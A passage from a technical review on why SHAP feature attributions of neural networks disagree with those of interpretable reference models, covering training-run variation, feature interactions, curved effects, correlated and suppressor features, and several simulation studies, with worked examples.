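A network's agreement with the reference model can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the agreement between two networks. Because $\sqrt{\rho}$ is higher than $\rho$, a network can agree more with the reference model than with a second network. In the cancer study by Hajjar and colleagues, for example, the small network agreed more with the logistic regression than with the deeper network.

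| Network–network correlation | Network–reference correlation | Highest possible | Estimated correlation with the common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the reference model has captured nearly everything the networks share, even though a correlation of 0.70 looks moderate on its own. In Thackshanaramana's tabular experiment, where networks correlated with each other at about 0.55, the limit is about 0.74. These are rough estimates, because real rank correlations vary from case to case and don't follow the model exactly.

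Averaging the attributions of several networks reduces the part that is peculiar to each run. With $m$ networks, the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}},$$

which for $\rho=0.55$ rises from 0.74 with one network to 0.96 with ten. But averaging assumes that the networks vary around a single typical explanation. If they split into two groups, as on Adult, the average may describe no network at all, which Bensmail calls a "ghost explanation". It is therefore worth checking for groups before averaging, and comparing the reference model with each group separately if there are any.

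The benchmark also depends on what varies between the networks. Apicella and colleagues' results suggest that networks with the same initial weights would agree too well and make a reference model look worse than it is. The explainer also adds variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* separates this from the variation between networks by using one seed for training and another for SHAP's background data, so changing only the training seed shows how much the networks themselves differ.

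Many comparisons between networks and interpretable models don't measure how well the explanations of separately trained copies of the same network agree. Lai and colleagues, for instance, don't report the overlap between two separately trained LSTMs, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the LSTM's and the SVM's explanations is due to architecture and how much to a single training run.

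### Transformers and tabular foundation models

The benchmark is harder to apply to tabular foundation models, a newer kind of transformer pretrained on a large number of tables, many of them artificial. Such a model takes a user's whole table as input and predicts the outcome for a new row without changing its weights, so there is no training run on that table to repeat. A fair benchmark would need several separately pretrained models, or at least different foundation models with similar accuracy.

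These models compete with boosted trees on accuracy, but not on every dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on diabetes data and XGBoost scored 0.828, a difference smaller than the reported spread. On MIMIC, a set of hospital records, TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and XGBoost 0.819. These scores don't show whether TabPFN-3 uses the same features as the trees.

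Explaining tabular foundation models used to be slow, which made large comparisons impractical. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes ShapPFN, which produces Shapley values along with its predictions in 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Its values account for 96.3% of the variation in KernelSHAP's. These results don't measure agreement with an interpretable model, but at that speed a researcher could compare such a model's explanations with those of a logistic regression on thousands of cases.

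For large language models, a second training run is usually too expensive. Bensmail suggests comparing several fine-tuning runs or saved checkpoints instead. But fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights, so they probably understate how much independently trained models would differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds every model around the same library of concepts, whose contributions add up to the output. This makes explanations from different runs directly comparable, although two runs could still weight the same concepts differently.

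## Why do interactions and curved effects drive the explanations apart?

A reference model agrees well with a network on one dataset and badly on another partly because the network can represent patterns that a simple model cannot. A linear model gives each feature a straight-line effect and adds the effects up. A network can also learn curved effects, such as a risk that is high for both the youngest and the oldest patients, and interactions, in which one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Differences between training runs also limit how closely the two can match, but they don't explain why agreement varies between datasets.

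If the data contain no interactions or curved effects, the network and the linear model can both learn the true rule. They are then the same function, so SHAP gives them the same explanation when run with the same settings. A network that learns interactions or curved effects must differ from the linear model, although it may still rank the features in the same order.

### An example with one interaction

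Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the outcome is

$$y=x_1+3x_1x_2.$$

When $x_2=1$, this equals $4x_1$, so raising $x_1$ raises the outcome. When $x_2=-1$, it equals $-2x_1$, so raising $x_1$ lowers the outcome. The linear model with the smallest squared error is $y=x_1$. Its slope of 1 is the average of 4 and −2, and it gives $x_2$ no weight because $x_2$ has no effect on average. Its SHAP values are $(x_1,\,0)$.

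For a network that has learned the rule, the average output is 0. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the expected output to $x_1$, and $x_2$ then adds $3x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ comes first, it changes nothing, and $x_1$ then adds $x_1+3x_1x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$(\phi_1,\phi_2)=(x_1+1.5x_1x_2,\;1.5x_1x_2).$$

The table lists all four inputs. A positive output counts as one label and a negative output as the other.

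| x1 | x2 | Network's output | Linear model's output | Same label? | Network's SHAP values | Linear model's SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 1 | yes | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | −4 | −1 | yes | (−2.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | no | (−0.5, −1.5) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | no | (0.5, 1.5) | (−1, 0) |

On the two inputs where the models predict the same label, both have $x_1$ as the top feature. On the other two, the network's top feature is $x_2$, and its attribution for $x_1$ has the opposite sign to the linear model's. A study that compared only inputs with matching predictions would report 100% agreement on the top feature, when agreement across all four inputs is 50%. It would also miss the reversal in the effect of $x_1$, because $x_2$ is +1 in every row it kept.

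Agreement here also depends on how the features are ranked. The two models order the features oppositely on the last two inputs when ranking by absolute value, but they agree on all four inputs when ranking by signed value. This is because the network adds the same amount, $1.5x_1x_2$, to both features' attributions, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

This example is extreme because the linear model gets only half the labels right, but the explanations can also disagree when both models get every label right. Adding a third independent feature gives $y=x_1+3x_1x_2+5x_3$. The best linear model is now $y=x_1+5x_3$, and both outputs always have the same sign as $x_3$. When $x_2=-1$, the network's attributions have sizes 0.5, 1.5 and 5, while the linear model's have sizes 1, 0 and 5. The rank correlation is 0.5 on those inputs and 1 on the rest.

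### How SHAP divides the credit

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out how SHAP treats interactions in general. They write a model as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

There are many ways to divide a function like this, but each version of SHAP corresponds to exactly one of them. In marginal SHAP, $f_i$ is the average output with feature $i$ held at its value, minus the overall average. The pair term $f_{ij}$ is what the two features add together beyond their separate terms. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

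$$\phi_i=f_i+\frac12\sum_j f_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk}+\dots$$

SHAP splits each interaction evenly among the features in it. In the example, $f_1=x_1$, $f_2=0$ and $f_{12}=3x_1x_2$, so SHAP adds $1.5x_1x_2$ to each feature's own term.

An additive model has only single-feature terms, so SHAP recovers its curves exactly, whatever their shape. This holds for marginal SHAP even when the features are correlated, but conditional SHAP requires them to be independent. When Bordt and von Luxburg ran the standard KernelSHAP software on a trained additive model, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

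This result makes it possible to separate the sources of disagreement. Suppose the reference model $g$ is additive, with each curve $g_i$ shifted to average zero. Subtracting its SHAP value from the network's gives

$$\phi_i^f-\phi_i^g=(f_i-g_i)+\frac12\sum_j f_{ij}+\dots$$

The bracket is the difference between the two models' curves, and everything after it comes from the network's interactions. A linear model can differ from the network in both ways. An additive model that has learned the network's curves differs only through the interactions, so it is often a better reference model.

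You can't tell from a single SHAP value which kind of term produced it. An attribution of 2.5 could come from a feature acting alone or, as in the table, partly from its interaction with another feature. Contributions from different terms can also cancel. If $y=x_1x_2-x_1x_3$ and all three features are +1, then $x_1$ gets $0.5-0.5=0$, although it appears in every term of the rule.

Comparing SHAP values across many cases can reveal an interaction. In an additive model, all cases with the same value of a feature have the same marginal SHAP value for it. In the example, cases with $x_1=1$ have SHAP values for $x_1$ of either 2.5 or −0.5, so the model must contain an interaction. Plotting a network's SHAP values against each feature is therefore a simple way to check whether any additive reference model could match the network.

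Interactions in a model don't have to come from the data. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features per term, giving larger terms more weight. The example's score is $(1\times1+2\times3)/(1+3)=1.75$. On four real datasets, classifiers with similar accuracy could have very different scores. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. A black box can therefore disagree with an additive model because of interactions that don't help it predict.

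### Does an interaction guarantee disagreement?

Thackshanaramana accompanied the tabular experiments with a theorem about the agreement gap $\Delta$. Among pairs of models that give the same labels, $\Delta$ is the average rank correlation between two tree models minus the average between a tree model and a linear model. Under the theorem, if the true rule contains an interaction, $\Delta$ stays above some positive number however much data the models have, and adding interactions never reduces it. The gap is zero only if the rule is additive or the two model classes can represent the same functions.

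The theorem as stated is false in several ways, but part of the argument is sound. A feature's SHAP value can depend on other features in a tree model but not in a linear model, and more data won't remove this difference.

Curved effects can make the explanations disagree even when the rule is additive, with no interactions. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, with $y=3x_1^2+x_2$. Because the curve for $x_1$ is symmetrical, the best straight line through it is flat, and the best linear model is $y=1+x_2$. Its SHAP values are $(0,\,x_2)$, while those of a model that has learned the rule are $(3x_1^2-1,\,x_2)$. The two models have different top features in about 68% of cases. An additive reference model that can fit curves would remove this disagreement.

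Curves that only rise or only fall reduce agreement much less than curves that change direction, such as U-shapes and double peaks. For example, if $y=x^2$ and $x$ runs from 0 to 1, the attributions of the best straight line and those of the true curve have a correlation of 0.97.

An interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged. If we replace the 3 with 0.8 in the first example, so that $y=x_1+0.8x_1x_2$, the network's SHAP values become $(x_1+0.4x_1x_2,\,0.4x_1x_2)$. The first is always larger in magnitude than the second, so the rank correlation with the linear model is 1 on every input. An interaction affects the rank correlation only if it is large enough to reorder the features. There are two errors in the proof here: a change in an attribution's sign is not necessarily a change in rank, and not every interaction produces such sign changes.

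Correlated features do not necessarily interact, so their presence does not justify Thackshanaramana's view that the theorem's assumption is mild on the grounds that virtually every real table with correlated features satisfies it. The rule $y=x_1+x_2$ has no interaction even if the two features are almost identical, and the first example has a strong interaction between independent features. The number of features, which the study uses as evidence for its claim about interaction strength, is also a poor measure of interaction strength. A rule with hundreds of features can be additive, while one with two features can consist entirely of an interaction.

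The proof also relies on label agreement to show that two tree models will converge on the same SHAP values. But the models $x_1+3x_1x_2+5x_3$ and $x_1+5x_3$ always give the same label and have different SHAP values, and a tree ensemble could represent either. Applying SHAP to the labels instead of the scores would avoid this problem, but then a tree and a linear model that always gave the same label would also have the same SHAP values, and the gap would disappear. Two tree models do converge if training drives both to the true probabilities, but that is a different assumption from label agreement.

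Thackshanaramana extends the theorem to any two classes of model that can represent different functions. But with no limit on size, tree ensembles and networks can both approximate practically any function, so the theorem does not explain a gap between them. The measured disagreement must come from something else, such as limited data, limited model size or the way each model learns.

### Curves and interactions on real data

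Imitating a network with progressively richer interpretable models can show how much it relies on these patterns. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) did this in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* for networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The table shows how well the networks and their surrogates predicted the true outcomes. It gives the typical error for the first two datasets (lower is better) and the area under the ROC curve for the other three (higher is better).

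| Dataset | Network | Linear surrogate | Additive surrogate | Additive surrogate with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare (hourly bike rentals) | 0.38 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loan (risk scores) | 1.91 | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 94.06 | 86.91 | 90.75 | 90.75 |
| Pneumonia | 82.18 | 82.06 | 82.24 | 82.23 |
| FICO (credit) | 79.37 | 79.16 | 79.42 | 79.44 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, even the linear surrogate predicted almost as well as the network. Little in data like these would make a network and a logistic regression differ, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that they rely on the same features. On the bike data, the linear surrogate lost most of the network's accuracy.

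Curves mattered more than interactions on the bike and loan data, the two datasets scored by typical error. Moving from the linear to the additive surrogate closed 54% of the gap in squared error to the network on the bike data and 77% on the loan data. Adding terms for pairs of features closed another 34% and 12%. These figures may overstate the role of curves because the linear surrogate kept only some of the features, but bike rentals do follow a clear curve, with peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. On Magic, the additive surrogate scored the same with and without pair terms, which is odd because a decision tree did better there (91.44), suggesting that interactions matter.

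If the best additive imitation of a network loses a lot of accuracy, an additive model trained on the same data will probably miss the same patterns, although these surrogates are not themselves reference models.

For the bike network, the sum of the individual SHAP values for each case predicted rentals with an error of 0.37. When Tan and colleagues averaged each feature's SHAP values over all cases with the same value of that feature, the error rose to 1.02. Much of what SHAP attributed to each feature therefore depended on the values of the other features.

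They also tested whether networks learn an additive rule when the data follow one. They simulated 50,000 cases from a sum of curves in eight independent features and added two irrelevant features. An additive model trained on these data had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the large network and 0.46 for a network with a single layer of eight units. So a network can disagree with an additive model just because it has learned the curves less well.

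An additive surrogate of the large network had an error of 0.12, slightly lower than the network's own. This suggests that the network had also learned a few interactions that were not in the data, and that the surrogate removed them. If so, those interactions caused very roughly a quarter of the network's squared error, and inaccurate curves caused the rest.

A linear model would have done far worse on these data. The eighth feature contributes $x_8^4+2\cos(\pi x_8)$, which varies more than any other feature's contribution except the first. Because this curve is symmetric around zero, the best linear model would give the feature no weight.

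### When the data are additive

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) ran larger simulations without interactions or correlated features. Each dataset had 12 features whose effects were straight lines, bent lines or functions with jumps. They trained 200 networks for each setting and correlated every feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

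When the features had a mean of zero and equal spread, SHAP-type methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT followed the true effects closely for every shape. Plain gradients did not, even for straight lines, because they measure how fast the output changes with a feature, not how much the feature contributes. Gradient × input worked for straight lines but did much worse on the other shapes. For example, the slope is zero on both sides of a jump, so the method assigns the feature almost no effect.

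These results support the first half of the argument. When the data are additive, networks can learn the right curves and suitable explainers can recover them, so an additive reference model should largely agree with the network. But the scores compare each feature's estimated effect only with its true effect, so they don't measure whether the explainers rank the features correctly for a single case.

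Koenen and Wright conclude that explainers disagree mainly because they measure effects from different baselines, such as zero or the average case. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, attribute the disagreement to interactions instead. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies used different setups. Koenen and Wright's data had no interactions that could cause disagreement, while Laberge and colleagues removed the differences in baseline by using the same background data for every explainer.

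### Explainers treat interactions differently

Laberge and colleagues compared three explainers. Partial dependence averages the model's output with one feature held fixed and ignores that feature's interactions. SHAP splits each interaction equally among its features. Permutation importance, in the form they use, counts the whole interaction for every feature in it. They proved that all three agree if the model is additive, so any disagreement means the model contains interactions.

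This difference also affects comparisons between two models. Here are the explanations from the first example for the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$.

| Explainer | Network: x1, x2 | Linear model: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| SHAP | −0.5, −1.5 | 1, 0 |
| Permutation importance | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |

Partial dependence gives the network and the linear model the same explanation on all four inputs, although the two models are very different functions. A researcher who used only this method would conclude that they work the same way.

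For a random forest trained on the bike data, permutation importance ranked whether it was a working day second among the features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The variable matters mainly because it changes the effect of the hour. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

To reduce such disagreements, Laberge and colleagues divide the data into regions in which the model is closer to additive. Their method, called an FD-Tree, works as follows:

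1. Take a sample of cases, 600 in their experiments, and measure how far the model is from additive on it.
2. Try splitting the sample on each of the features that interact most, and choose the feature and threshold that leave the two parts closest to additive.
3. Repeat within each part, up to a chosen depth.
4. Explain the model separately in each region, using only cases from that region as background data.

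In the first example, splitting on $x_2$ is enough to make all three explainers agree within each region. The rule is $4x_1$ in one region and $-2x_1$ in the other.

In tests on random forests and boosted trees, with six datasets and five random seeds, FD-Trees up to three levels deep reduced disagreement more than random splits or an ordinary decision tree fitted to the model's output did. The comparison with the ordinary tree matters because attributions tend to shrink within a small region, which reduces the distance between them even if the explainers disagree as much as before in relative terms. The only neural network tested was in a small artificial example.

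On Adult, the census data on income, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married people from everyone else. Among older people, the attribution for age was negative if they were married and positive if they were not. A logistic regression without interaction terms has one weight for age, so it cannot express this difference. This interaction may be another reason, besides the encoding of the categories, why XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed so often on Adult.

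The same idea could improve the reference model. A researcher could fit a separate logistic regression in each region, instead of one for the whole dataset, and compare each with the network there. In the first example, two linear models would match the network exactly. Laberge and colleagues compared explainers on one model at a time, so they did not test this.

### Training a network so that explainers agree

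Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the network instead of the explanation. They trained it to predict well and, at the same time, to have similar explanations under two explainers. The training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{prediction loss}-\lambda\,[\mu s+(1-\mu)p],$$

where $s$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations, $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their values, and $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts. The printed formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a slip.

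The two explainers were the gradient and Integrated Gradients. If the gradient at each input equals the average gradient along the path that Integrated Gradients takes to that input, the function is probably close to linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore suspected that this training would make networks more linear.

This training increased agreement, even between explainers that were not used in it. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For LIME and SmoothGrad, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks remained more accurate than a logistic regression on all three datasets. The explanations also did not become meaningless. When the researchers added random features to the electricity data, LIME ranked one of them in its top five in 9.1% of cases after this training, compared with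 11.8% after ordinary training.

To measure linearity, they took flat slices through the input space, fitted a linear model to the network's output on each slice, and recorded the average error. As $\lambda$ increased, the error fell and the output's contours became straighter. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that linearity alone is not enough to make the explanations agree.

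This conclusion may be too strong, because the error depends on the scale of the output. Halving all of a network's log-odds would halve the error without making the function more linear, and a penalty on large weights tends to shrink the output in this way. The contour plots are better evidence that agreement training made the networks more linear, since shrinking the output doesn't straighten its contours. Explainers can disagree even about a perfectly linear model, because SHAP values and coefficients can rank its features differently.

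Schwarzschild and colleagues used logistic regression only to set a minimum accuracy. It is still unknown whether a network trained this way also has explanations closer to those of a logistic regression, but one could easily test this with their set-up.

### Networks often learn the linear part first

Ordinary training may already favour functions that resemble a linear model, at least at the start. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for during training. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Their measure is

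$$\mu=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L).$$

$I(F;Y)$ is the amount of information that the network's predictions $F$ carry about the true labels $Y$. The second term is the amount they add once the linear classifier's predictions $L$ are known. If that term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

The experiments used three image tasks and one artificial task. Early in training, $\mu$ stayed close to $I(F;Y)$ until the network was about as accurate as the best linear classifier. The network then improved by learning nonlinear patterns, while $\mu$ stayed roughly constant. In one image task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's success at the end of the first stage. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%.

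A network trained on the first example would presumably learn something like $y=x_1$ before it learned the interaction. At that point its SHAP values would be $(x_1,\,0)$, the same as the linear model's. The length of training could therefore affect how well the two explanations agree.

The evidence for this is indirect because the measure compares predictions, not attributions. Nakkiran and colleagues also warn that the boundary between a network's two labels may be very complex early in training, even when a linear classifier gives nearly the same predictions. SHAP runs the network on altered cases that may not resemble real data, and the network and the linear classifier could behave quite differently on those cases.

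According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), networks first learn to give the best constant answer, whatever the input. A constant function has SHAP values of zero, so a ranking of features at that stage would be mostly noise. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) relates the later stages to the data. In *Position*'s summary, networks first pick up differences between the average features of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. *Position* adds that networks may actually prefer patterns that are common in the data, which often happen to be simple.

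In the first example, each feature averages zero for both labels, so a network trained only on the labels would learn nothing from the averages. The labels differ only in whether the two features have matching or opposite values. This is the simplest case of a parity rule, which depends on whether an odd or even number of chosen features are on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard networks learned such rules, but the number of training steps grew steeply with the number of features in the rule. Until a network learns the rule, it identifies the relevant features no better than the linear model does.

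The order in which a network learns patterns also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer alternative, on networks made only of linear layers. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, one at a time. The idealised Muon doesn't learn them one at a time, and it finishes learning the weaker patterns first. These networks cannot represent interactions, so it is unclear whether Muon would make ordinary networks agree less with a linear model.

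The amount of data may also matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. A complicated model takes longer to describe but leaves fewer errors to list. The saving in errors grows with the number of cases, so a complicated model shortens the total description only when there are enough cases. In their partly artificial test data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this account predicts. If a dataset contains interactions, a network's agreement with a linear model should therefore tend to fall as the dataset grows.

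## Why do correlated features, noise and small samples change the result?

A network and a reference model can explain their predictions differently even when both can learn the true rule, because the data may not determine which features a good model uses. If two columns carry nearly the same information, a model can predict equally well from either one or from a mixture of both. Noise and small samples also make it harder to tell a slightly better model from a slightly worse one.

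### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a table contains a feature $x_1$ and an exact copy of it, $x_2$, and the outcome is $y=x_1$. A linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ predicts perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$, so the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all work equally well, and collecting more rows would not help choose between them.

Which weights a researcher gets depends on the training method. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0), so ridge splits the weight equally. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so its penalty doesn't favour either. A common lasso algorithm adjusts one weight at a time and gives everything to the feature it adjusts first, which produces (1, 0). (Both penalties also shrink the weights slightly, which these figures ignore.)

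In a network, the split depends on the random starting weights. Each unit in the first layer has one weight for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$. Because the columns are identical, training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. For example, a single linear unit that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3). A penalty on large weights gradually shrinks the difference and moves the network towards ridge's equal split.

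The table shows the SHAP values for a case in which both features equal 2 and their average is 0.

| Model | Weights | Marginal SHAP: x1, x2 | Conditional SHAP: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ridge | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Linear unit, one seed | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.4, 0.6 | 1, 1 |
| An extreme solution | 3, −2 | 6, −4 | 1, 1 |

Marginal SHAP breaks the correlation by creating cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. These cases never occur in the data, so training doesn't constrain the models' predictions for them. Conditional SHAP preserves the correlation, so each feature determines the other. Whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole prediction, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of the prediction for every model that predicts these data perfectly, including nonlinear ones.

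The choice of SHAP variant can therefore create or hide disagreement. With marginal SHAP, the explanations of the lasso and ridge models differ, although the models give the same prediction for every real case. With conditional SHAP, the explanations are identical, although the lasso model doesn't use $x_2$. Marginal SHAP is better for auditing whether a model uses a forbidden feature, while conditional SHAP is better for checking whether two models rely on the same information. A study that used one variant for the network and the other for the reference model could find disagreement between two identical models, since the lasso model gets (2, 0) from marginal SHAP and (1, 1) from conditional SHAP.

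Exact copies are rare in real tables, but strongly correlated features cause similar problems. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that one model outputs $x_1$ while another outputs $x_2$. For a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1.2$, marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the values (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1.2) in the second, so the models have different top features. Conditional SHAP gives (0.46, 0.54) and (0.45, 0.75), which makes $x_2$ the top feature for both models, even though the first doesn't use it.

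One partial remedy is to add the attributions of strongly correlated features together before ranking them. In the table above, the two marginal SHAP values sum to 2 for every model, and only the split between the features differs.

### Features that help without being related to the outcome

Correlation can also give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two sensors in a brain recording. One picks up the brain signal $s$ along with a disturbance $d$, such as a heartbeat, so $x_1=s+d$. The other picks up only the disturbance, so $x_2=d$. The best linear model is $x_1-x_2$, with weights 1 and −1, because subtracting $x_2$ leaves exactly $s$. Anyone who read the weights as importances would conclude that both sensors matter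 equally, although $x_2$ contains no brain signal.

A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, which means it is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model predicts better if it compares each patient's blood pressure with the normal level for that age. The model then gives age a weight even though age is unrelated to the disease.

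In another of the 2013 examples, the sensor without any signal gets twice the weight of the informative one, partly because its readings vary much less. Multiplying each weight by the sensor's standard deviation gives about 1.8 for the informative sensor and 0.8 for the other, so a ranking by average SHAP value would still put the informative sensor first.

Explanations of single cases can look worse. Suppose the brain signal is −1 and the heartbeat is 2, so that $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$ and the model's output is −1. With averages of zero, marginal SHAP gives +1 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The suppressor, $x_2$, ranks first, and the informative sensor, $x_1$, seems to push the prediction the wrong way. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, conditional SHAP gives −0.25 to $x_1$ and −0.75 to $x_2$. This corrects the sign for $x_1$, but the suppressor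 still ranks first.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzed many explainers on a two-feature problem with a suppressor variable. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular explainers performed poorly on simulated data with suppressors. Later work, such as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), aims to reduce these attributions in nonlinear models.

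For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is $s$, which is unrelated to the heartbeat, so $x_2$ gets a score of exactly zero. But a feature the model ignores can still get a high score if it is correlated with the output, so this measure is a better guide to the data than to the model.

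The measure can also miss interactions. In the parity rule $y=x_1x_2$, neither feature covaries with $y$, although together they determine it. The definition of importance that Wilming and colleagues use would also exclude both features, because it counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome by itself. They acknowledge that their analysis is limited to linear data and leave interactions to future work.

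Suppressors stop the reference model's coefficients from showing which features are related to the outcome, but they don't necessarily reduce agreement. A network and a logistic regression that both subtract the heartbeat will give similar explanations. The explanations will differ if only one model uses the suppressor, for instance because a lasso penalty removed it from the regression.

### Explanations tested against 81 known rules

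Many researchers read a black box's explanation as evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 181 papers from business research that used SHAP or LIME, and found that 42.5% did this. The March 2026 revision of their study tests the practice on 81 simulated datasets, one for each combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
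|---|---|
| Number of features | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of features | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Number of squared terms in the rule | 0, 5 or 10 |
| Number of interactions in the rule | 0, 5 or 10 |

The true rule adds up the features, their squares and their products, each multiplied by a random coefficient. The label depends on whether this total, plus a little noise, is positive. Each dataset has 5,000 rows. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues searched among boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and other models, and kept the most accurate.

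They then measured how well the model's explanations matched the rule. For strength alignment, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the model and once for the true rule, and took the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For direction alignment, they moved one feature up or down and recorded how often its SHAP value moved in the same direction as the true outcome. They used similar scores for LIME.

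Alignment was high on average but much lower on some datasets, with SHAP's strength alignment falling to about 0.5. Higher accuracy improved alignment but did not guarantee it. Among models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, each increase of five percentage points raised SHAP's direction alignment by about 0.10. But even the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three points of one another, could differ widely. On one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one of these models and 11th in another.

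Squared terms and interactions lowered alignment, but correlation between features lowered it the most. That effect is large for a single correlated pair among 10 to 30 features, and many real tables have far more correlation.

Some of the misalignment was unavoidable because, in a third of the datasets, the correlated pair consisted of exact copies. If the rule gives the copies weights of 0.9 and −0.2, any model that gives them a total of 0.7 predicts equally well, and the original weights can't be recovered from the data. Even a perfect explainer applied to a perfect predictor could therefore report different weights from the rule's.

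Wang and colleagues then asked whether agreement among the ten models could show which explanations to trust. They calculated the average agreement between pairs of models for each dataset, then correlated these averages with the datasets' alignment scores.

| Agreement among the ten models | SHAP strength | SHAP direction | LIME strength | LIME direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation agreement | 0.792 | 0.326 | 0.695 | 0.217 |
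| Prediction agreement | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.023 | 0.131 |

When the models' SHAP rankings agreed with one another, they also tended to match the true rule. How often the models predicted the same label told us almost nothing about whether their rankings matched the rule. Copied features help explain this difference, because models that split the weight between two copies differently can make identical predictions but have different SHAP values. The 0.792 figure describes a tendency across datasets, so ten models could still share the same mistake on any one dataset.

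More interactions in the rule sharply reduced prediction agreement but had no consistent effect on explanation agreement. Of the four settings, only correlation between features had a statistically significant effect on explanation agreement, and that effect was small. This experiment mostly compared flexible models that can all learn interactions, so interactions could still make a network disagree with a linear model.

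Averaging the explanations of the ten models did not solve the problem. The paper also contradicts itself about how averaging affected SHAP's direction alignment, which improved according to the main text but got significantly worse according to the appendix.

### How noise and sample size leave the choice open

The noise level and the number of rows were the same in all 81 datasets, so that experiment can't show the effect of either. A small calculation shows how they combine with correlation. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation $c$, and let the outcome be $x_1$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A researcher wants to know whether $x_1$ alone is responsible or whether both features contribute equally. A linear regression has to answer this from the difference $x_1-x_2$, which has a variance of only $2(1-c)$. To separate the weights (1, 0) from (0.5, 0.5) by two standard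 errors, it needs about

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{1-c}$$

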